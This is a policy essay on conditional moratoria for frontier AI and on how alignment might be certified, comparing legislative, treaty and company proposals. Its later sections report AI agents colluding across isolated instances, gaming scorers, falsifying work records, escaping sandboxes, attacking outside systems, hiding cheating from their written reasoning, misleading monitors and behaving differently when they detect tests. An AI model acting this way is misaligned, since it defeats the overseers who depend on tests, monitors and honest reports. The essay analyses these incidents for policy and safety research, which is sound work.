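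A cap on computing gets weaker as researchers learn to train better models with fewer operations. MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This rule is far more intrusive than anything in the nuclear moratoria, which stopped construction but left scientists free to study reactors.

The halt is meant to last until AI can be developed without the dangers that the treaty addresses, which include extinction, conflict between states and misuse. The treaty therefore sets a technical condition for ending the halt, at least in outline, and member governments would have to judge when they had met it. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

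### Plans to pace the frontier

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants an international agreement. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* describes one that would control when companies develop AI above a given level of capability, as part of a wider set of policies. In that plan, countries coordinate before any of them regulates seriously at home. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* instead suggests starting with American rules and extending them abroad as soon as possible.

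The post followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The post sets out four options, which the group calls tentative.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Regulators could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money but could not train anything new. They could still stockpile data for later training and find ways to run existing models more efficiently. AI Futures Project regards this pause as a stopgap until the government has measures that allow training to resume.

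Another option would let companies train models, but with little computing power. At least 70 per cent of their computing power would go to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by the same amount as if another 5 per cent went directly to that work.

Companies would have to publish almost all of the code and results from their safety share. Auditors would then not need to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used the share to improve its models would fund the work alone, and its competitors could use the results. But a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, making those experiments less relevant to its real models. The group would start with a share of about 5 per cent and raise it if the arrangement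 worked.

Instead of using these shares, the government could limit which models can be used for AI research. The group's best guess is that it should allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI was improving, the further behind the frontier these models would be, so the rule would do little to hinder research if progress were slow.

The group would most prefer a limit on risk, if governments could run it well. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and regulators would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company over the limit would have to reduce its risk, for example by withdrawing a misaligned model or using a safer design.

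The group's illustrative limit averages about 1 per cent per company per month. It supposes that at full speed the most dangerous stretch of development would last a year and a half and carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which the limit could reduce to about 40 per cent. If *n* companies each run a monthly risk *r* for *m* months, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

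1 − (1 − *r*)^(*nm*).

With three companies, a monthly risk of 1 per cent and 18 months, this comes to 42 per cent, close to the group's figure. If slower development stretched the period to three years, the risk would be 66 per cent. To cap the total risk, a monthly limit therefore has to fall as the period gets longer.

The group itself calls the limit enormously high and notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Sweden limits the annual risk from its waste repository to one in a million for the most exposed people. The AI limit is much higher partly because the group bases it on what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. If China sped up, regulators could relax the limit.

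### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most developed American proposal for a halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled the legislation on 23 September.

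*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says the pause would last until a new federal regulator "is up and running and has established clear rules and model review processes". The rules must be meant to ensure safe development, but the pause could end without anyone finding that researchers had solved alignment or that any particular model was safe.

Afterwards, companies would operate under a licensing system, with each responsible for its own product. They would have to submit plans to the new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing a model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

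The department would itself do the work that ends the pause, as the NRC did during its licensing halt of 2012–14. California's Energy Commission, by contrast, has to wait for another agency. A department that wanted AI development to restart could write its rules quickly. If Congress never funded the department, or the president never appointed anyone to run it, the pause would continue. A president who disliked regulation would therefore have a reason to set up the department and have it adopt weak rules.

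The permanent ban has no condition for lifting it, so only another Act of Congress could end it. It would be closer to Austria's law against nuclear power stations than to California's moratorium. It also covers more than its name suggests. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary sets a lower threshold, covering any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

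Under that wording, an official could plausibly argue that some models on sale in 2026 are already superintelligent. They have solved mathematical problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. If a court agreed, lifting the pause would do little for the frontier companies, because the permanent ban would still cover their best models. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this problem by applying the term only to systems that outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

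Casar also pointed to the bill's ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, a ban on the ability to deceive could cover many existing models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped AI would produce medical breakthroughs.

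The secretary running the department would decide which systems count as "advanced", using a threshold that could change as the technology improved. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would also have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligent system. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years or be barred from the industry for ten. Companies that broke it would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

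Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar said some critics, including people in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

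The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses and take over in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to legislate, though the White House may resist. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

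In March 2026, Sanders had already introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress enacts a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate (2026)). Companies could have kept training models in their existing data centers. Because the condition for ending the halt is a vote, Congress could meet it at any time with a strong law or, if nobody enforced the wording strictly, a weak one.

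### What the companies have promised

Companies have also made conditional promises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first policy of its kind. The policy sorted models into safety levels and required stronger protections at each one. If the company's models became more dangerous before the matching protections were ready, it had to pause training until they were. This was a conditional moratorium on a single company, and Anthropic itself judged whether the protections were ready.

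Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its general promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic was leading the field and also considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic could therefore continue without the required safeguards if it had a strong rival, whereas the original policy called for a pause whenever safeguards were late.

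OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, contains a similar halt for the most extreme cases. If a model reaches a capability that OpenAI classes as "critical", such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat, the company is to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

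Google DeepMind left itself more choice in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024. If a model approached a dangerous capability before protections were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or take additional precautions instead.

The exceptions for rivals address the risk that a careful company that stops alone will lose customers and influence to a careless one, which may leave the world no safer. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* recommends that companies promise not to advance faster than they safely can, but it too would excuse a company that was falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". In a close race, nearly every company can point to a competitor it considers less cautious, so the exception may apply most of the time.

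Some executives have said they would accept a halt if everyone else did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. The release conditions of the nuclear moratoria did not depend on what other jurisdictions did, perhaps because a state like California had little to gain from building reactors faster than others.

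### Speed limits instead of a halt

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed slowing AI development without halting it, for two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was increasingly doing the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

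His September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and the way companies train them;
- companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult;
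- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first of these immediately. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and evaluators would confirm that they had. As Amodei describes their job, the evaluators observe, report and advise. If a law also let them hold back a model until they were satisfied, that model would be under a conditional halt.

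In November, Amodei (2026) was blunter about a general pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons are that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed this. He proposes a law that would require companies to assess their risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI, and govern the pace of frontier development as a whole.

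The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, while Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If each model must wait *W* days before helping to build its successor, and building the successor then takes *T* days, the number of generations in a year is at most

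365 ÷ (*W* + *T*).

Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. A 14-day wait would allow 26, which would hardly restrain anyone at present. The limit also doesn't restrict the size of each step, so a company could wait 90 days and then make a very large jump.

The waiting period is therefore a short fixed-term pause that repeats with every model. Anthropic has also delayed some of its own training, Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh says the delay is at least six weeks and moves the start of work on the next model from November to January.

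Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of a man whose company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the proposed legislation but considered Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". These objections apply more to the decision about what counts as adequate time to align a model than to the waiting period itself, which an inspector could check against a calendar.

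### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's title is unrelated to the ban that Sanders and Casar want. Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

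*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies accepted. The companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team test those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

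The accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to stop development, even after a failed audit. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though it states that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves, and reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord's outside auditors resemble the evaluators in Amodei's plan.

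### Which of these are conditional moratoria?

The table lists the terms of the main proposals. "If nobody acts" means what happens if no one takes any further step after the measure takes effect.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt | Who decides | Enforcement | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training above GPT-4's level | At least six months passing | Laboratories | Government moratorium if they refuse | The minimum term runs out |
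| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | None named | None specified | Halt continues |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | Development becoming safe | Member governments | Chip tracking and inspection | Halt continues |
| Data center bill, 2026 | New data centers | An AI safety law | Congress | Federal law | Halt continues |
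| Sanders–Casar pause, 2026 | Advanced AI development | A working department with rules | The department | Site access, prison, dissolution | Halt continues |
| Sanders–Casar ban, 2026 | Superintelligence | Nothing short of a new law | Congress | Same penalties | Ban continues |
| AI Futures Project, temporary pause | Improving frontier models | Rules that allow training to resume | US government | Checks on computing use | Halt continues |
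| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Work that exceeds the limit | Estimated risk falling below it | Outside assessors | Federal regulation | Work within the limit continues |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | Development at "critical" capability | Adequate safeguards specified | OpenAI | Company policy | Halt continues |
| Amodei's speed limit, 2026 | Using a new model to build the next | 60 to 90 days passing | None needed | Proposed law | Wait ends |
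| White House accord, 2026 | Nothing | – | – | Voluntary | Development continues |

Conditional moratoria are fairly common on this list, but the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, the data center bill and the AI Futures Project's temporary pause would all end once certain institutions or laws are in place. Legislators and officials could end any of them without any advance in alignment research. That may be a sensible use of a pause if the main problem is that nobody is in charge of AI development, but it differs from California's 1976 moratorium, which ends only when a technical problem is solved.

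Only the Statement on Superintelligence and MIRI's draft treaty would halt development across the whole field until it was safe to proceed. OpenAI's halt at "critical" capability and Anthropic's original policy also have technical conditions, but each binds only one company, which can rewrite it. The AI Futures Project's risk limit would work similarly, except that outsiders would make the judgement. A company that could not get its estimated risk below the limit would have to stop the dangerous work, while a safer competitor could continue.

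The Sanders–Casar bill could still work much like the nuclear waste laws after its pause ended. The department would write the rules for approving advanced models, and it could refuse every application until a developer showed that it could control the model it was building. Such refusals would depend on the officials in charge and on whether they could specify what evidence would be enough.

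## What could count as showing that alignment is solved, and who could certify it?

No method available in 2026 can show that a frontier model will behave safely in every situation it might meet. Researchers can test a model, search it for hidden flaws, study its internal workings, prove limited facts about its surroundings and combine the results in a safety case. A certifier could reasonably use such evidence to approve one model for a stated use. The same evidence gives much weaker support for ending a moratorium on the whole field, because the next model may behave differently.

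A release condition for AI would therefore have to specify what "solved" applies to. It could apply to a single model, as a licence does, or to a training method that reliably produces aligned models, which is closer to the "demonstrated technology" in California's nuclear law. The condition would also have to specify whether control is enough. A company might use monitors and restricted access to keep a model from doing serious harm without knowing what goals the model has learned. Those protections could make today's model acceptable but might fail against a more capable one.

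### Counting failures

Behavioural tests provide the most direct evidence. Testers give a model tasks, some of which offer it a chance to cheat or cause harm, and count how often it does. Suppose they run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

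(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 150 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2 per cent. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. A model with a failure rate of one in a million would still fail about a thousand times in a billion tasks.

Testing a model on three million short questions would be practical, but some serious failures appear only in long tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. At ten hours each, three million trials would take 30 million hours, or 125 days with 10,000 copies of the model running at once. That is longer than Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

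The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. OpenAI's agents violated that assumption in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Counting these agents as 1,200 separate trials would greatly overstate how much the test could show.

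The trials must also resemble real use, which is harder to arrange. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing as serious apart from the seven runs involved, a rate of about one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. When Anthropic simulated a similar exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. That rate is probably too high for ordinary conditions, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Neither number is the model's failure rate in real use, because nobody knows how often such situations will arise.

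Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Running more of the old tests would not have revealed the problem, and the company has now added an exercise of this kind.

### When a model recognises the test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to classify records of conversations and longer tasks. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic,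 OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

This ability could undermine the statistical bound. Suppose a model recognises a share *d* of tests and always behaves well in those, but fails at rate *p* when it does not suspect a test. The failure rate that testers see is then (1 − *d*)*p*, so *n* trials without a failure show only that

*p* < 3 ÷ (*n*(1 − *d*)), approximately.

Three million clean trials give an upper bound of one in a million on the model's failure rate. That bound rises to one in 100,000 if the model recognises 90 per cent of the trials as tests, and if it recognises all of them there is no bound, however many trials are run.

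Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores show what a model can do when prompted, not whether it would notice a test unprompted or act differently if it did. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, offers some evidence on behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent otherwise. The other two open-weight models in the study also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. But this may only be because the most artificial tasks were both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. In one case a model reasoned that it might be expected to refuse if this was a test, but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

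Anthropic's simulated exercises suggest that artificial tests can also exaggerate the danger. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model believed that the situation was fake in some way. Because the situation was in fact simulated, some of those models might have behaved better in a real one. That is harder to argue for Mythos 5, because during the original incident it had also dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous.

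*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. The important question for a certifier is whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, and by how much. A high score for spotting tests is a reason to investigate this, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour changes.

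### Searching for planted flaws

Auditors look for harmful tendencies without knowing what they will find. Researchers can measure how good auditors are by planting a flaw in a model before the audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained each model not to disclose its behaviour.

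An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. For the group of models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

These rates show how much a clean audit should reassure a certifier. Let *q* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden flaw, and *s* the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result reduces the probability to

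*q*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *qs*).

If *q* is 10 per cent, a clean result with the best tool lowers it to about 4.5 per cent. At the detection rate for the hardest models, it falls only to about 8 per cent. Repeating the audit would help less than expected, because the same method may keep missing the same flaw.

Planted flaws still have an advantage over other evidence because somebody knows the right answer. A law could require auditors to find, say, 95 per cent of the flaws that an outside team had planted before their clean results counted. An auditor that passed would have shown that it could find the kinds of flaws in the trial, but it might still miss other kinds. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training to plant a behaviour can leave traces that make the behaviour easier to find than a flaw that develops during ordinary training.

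The investigator was also a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. In one earlier exercise with human auditors, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In another, auditors who could see only the models' answers could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

### Reading a model's reasoning and internal workings

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model. If they could identify the mechanisms behind its choices, they might detect a dangerous goal even in a model that behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test. To show convincingly that a model had no such goal, they would need to know that they had examined every mechanism that mattered, and current tools are far from making that possible.

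In the AuditBench experiments, tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but none did as well as the best prompting tools. One tool, meant to make models more honest, reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3 per cent. Models often produced false confessions of faults, which misled the investigator. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs that its statements might not match its internal state.

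Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which is much easier to read. This reasoning has helped investigators, including METR, but training can make it less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Features of its solutions associated with cheating rose by 26 per cent, while cheating-related words in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

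Google did not use the run for any production model, and the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But a certifier who only counted admissions would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse. If a law made clean reasoning the release condition, developers would have an incentive to train away the admissions, and they might do so without meaning to. The certifier would therefore need to inspect the training process as well as the finished model's reasoning.

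Written reasoning can mislead a monitor too. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the transcript of its incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent when Anthropic showed it only the actions and results. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake. In July they said the models appeared to have attacked real systems because the models believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September the company withdrew that explanation and admitted it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

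### Proofs and safety cases

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Such a proof, where one is possible, is stronger than any number of tests because it covers every case the assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought to try. For alignment, the main obstacle is stating the property, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of "does what its users intend" that covers the range of work a frontier model does.

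Engineers have a better chance of proving limited facts about a model's surroundings, for example that a program in a sealed test environment cannot send data to the internet. But such a proof could have been valid and still prevented neither of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents communicated through a service that they needed for installing software, which a proof could have left out. Anthropic's testing partner had built an environment whose instructions described the internet connection as closed when it was open, and a proof could have assumed that the configuration was correct.

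A safety case can combine proofs, tests, audits and monitoring, but it has to state what each piece of evidence supports and which assumptions it depends on. Anthropic (2025) tried this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The report based its argument on Claude Opus 4 and listed the conditions a later model would have to meet for the argument to cover it. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but a model that did not would need a new argument.

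Accepting a safety case would mean that reviewers had found no serious gap in the argument that a particular model was acceptably safe for a particular use. An accepted safety case is the best of these milestones for a regulator because the developer must set out its assumptions where others can challenge them. But pieces of evidence that seem separate can share a weakness. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, then its test results, its audits and the trials of its monitors may all look better than they should. More evidence of the same kind would then do little to strengthen the safety case.

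### Where the comparison with nuclear waste breaks down

As with a repository, nobody can test a frontier model under all the conditions it will face. But AI is easier to study in some ways. Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from chosen points in its incident, change the evidence it saw and watch what it did, whereas geologists can't rerun 100,000 years of groundwater flow.

A geologist may misread a borehole, but the rock does not adapt to the test or alter the record, as an AI system can. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to falsify or delete records of their own work because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check those records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

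Rock also changes little while people study it. Swedish researchers can keep learning about Forsmark for decades, but AI companies often replace their models within months. Anthropic tested eight of its models in two simulations based on the 2026 incidents. The table lists them roughly from oldest to newest.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment during coding work |
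|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic cautions that the results depend on details of the automated auditor, so small differences mean little. Large differences are still informative. Mythos 5 did much worse in the hacking exercise than the models before it. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its test environment during coding work, but it acted harmfully in a third of the hacking runs. A certifier who had approved Opus 4.7 would have had no good reason to approve Mythos 5 without new tests.

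California's Energy Commission would need to find only once that a disposal technology exists. One favourable finding could justify ending an AI moratorium only if it was about a training method and researchers had good evidence that the method would keep working as models became more capable. Otherwise each important model would need its own finding, which would amount to a licensing system.

### Who could make the finding?

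Developers have the best access to their models and can start testing during training, but they also earn money when a model passes. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that taught it to accept legitimate limits on a task and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. This didn't require bad faith, since the company was weighing uncertain evidence of a safety problem against clear evidence that customers would like the product. Anthropic (2026) had itself written in a June policy framework that "self-assessment is not enough".

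Outside evaluators working within a company would have less at stake, but they would need enough access and would have to be independent of the company's goodwill. METR's investigation of OpenAI only partly met those conditions. Three researchers spent a total of six days on the premises. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

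METR disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. This compromise is reasonable for an investigator who relies on invitations, but a certifier with the power to keep an industry closed should not have to make it.

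According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since given METR an initial eight weeks to examine its incidents and has let employees share confidential information with the investigators. Amodei compares the permanent evaluators he proposes to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is useful, but a company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators because they lack the legal powers that back a bank supervisor.

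Anthropic's June framework suggests some ways to keep evaluators independent. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, and an industry-wide fund could pay them. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Random assignment would also protect an evaluator that published a harsh report, since the company could not choose a different one next time.

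A government institute could have powers that private evaluators lack, and it does not need customers. It can also find problems developers have missed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

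Whoever certifies alignment would need real powers. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, should evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that under this plan the center could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. A shortage of staff at the center would therefore let models through by default, whereas under a conditional moratorium it would prolong the halt.

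Khan also notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, and that the center would develop its methods with the companies it was measuring. She thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. The government would first need access to the models, up-to-date methods and people who know how to use them, most of whom now work for the companies.

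Legislators can properly decide how much risk the public should accept, but they are badly placed to judge whether an audit missed something. They can also declare a technical condition satisfied for political reasons, as Senator McClure tried to do for nuclear waste in 1982. Scientific consensus is harder for one politician or company to control, but somebody would have to choose the experts, set the size of the majority and decide what to do about dissent. Many of the experts with the best access work for developers, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence from its incidents meant. Sweden's experience at Sternö, where a board overruled seven of eight geologists, suggests that a consensus needs legal force to decide anything.

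Even a clear technical success may not end a moratorium. In 1982 the member governments of the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, with a scientific assessment and a review of the limits planned by 1990. The Commission's scientists developed a cautious procedure for calculating how many whales people could catch without endangering the population, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. But governments could not agree on the inspection system they also wanted, and many opposed commercial whaling whatever the scientists found. Changing the limits required a three-quarters majority, and the zero limits stayed. Whaling countries could fairly complain that the scientific work had not brought them what they expected, though catch numbers had never been the only concern that supporters of the moratorium could fairly cite.

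An AI moratorium could avoid some of that resentment by separating the two decisions from the start. A government institute with legal rights of access, helped by randomly assigned outside evaluators, could decide whether the evidence met a published standard. The legislature could then vote on whether to accept the remaining risk. Developers would supply evidence and answer questions but have no vote, and researchers would know in advance that a favourable technical finding might not be enough to end the moratorium.

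## Could a state or Congress lawfully impose an AI moratorium of this kind?

Congress could almost certainly halt frontier AI development until a technical condition is met. A state probably could too, within narrower limits. The state would not need the economic purpose that saved California's nuclear moratorium, because no federal law reserves AI safety to a federal agency. However, Congress could take this power away from the states, and no court has yet ruled on an AI law of this kind.

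### Federal and state law in December 2026

Congress has several times considered overriding state AI laws but has not done so. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Legislators then left pre-emption out of the annual defence bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

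On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, and other agencies to look for grants they could withhold from the states concerned.

States continued to legislate on AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at frontier AI companies. These laws oversee development without halting it.

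Two draft bills in Congress would change state and federal powers over AI, but neither has become law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state moratorium would fit that description. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

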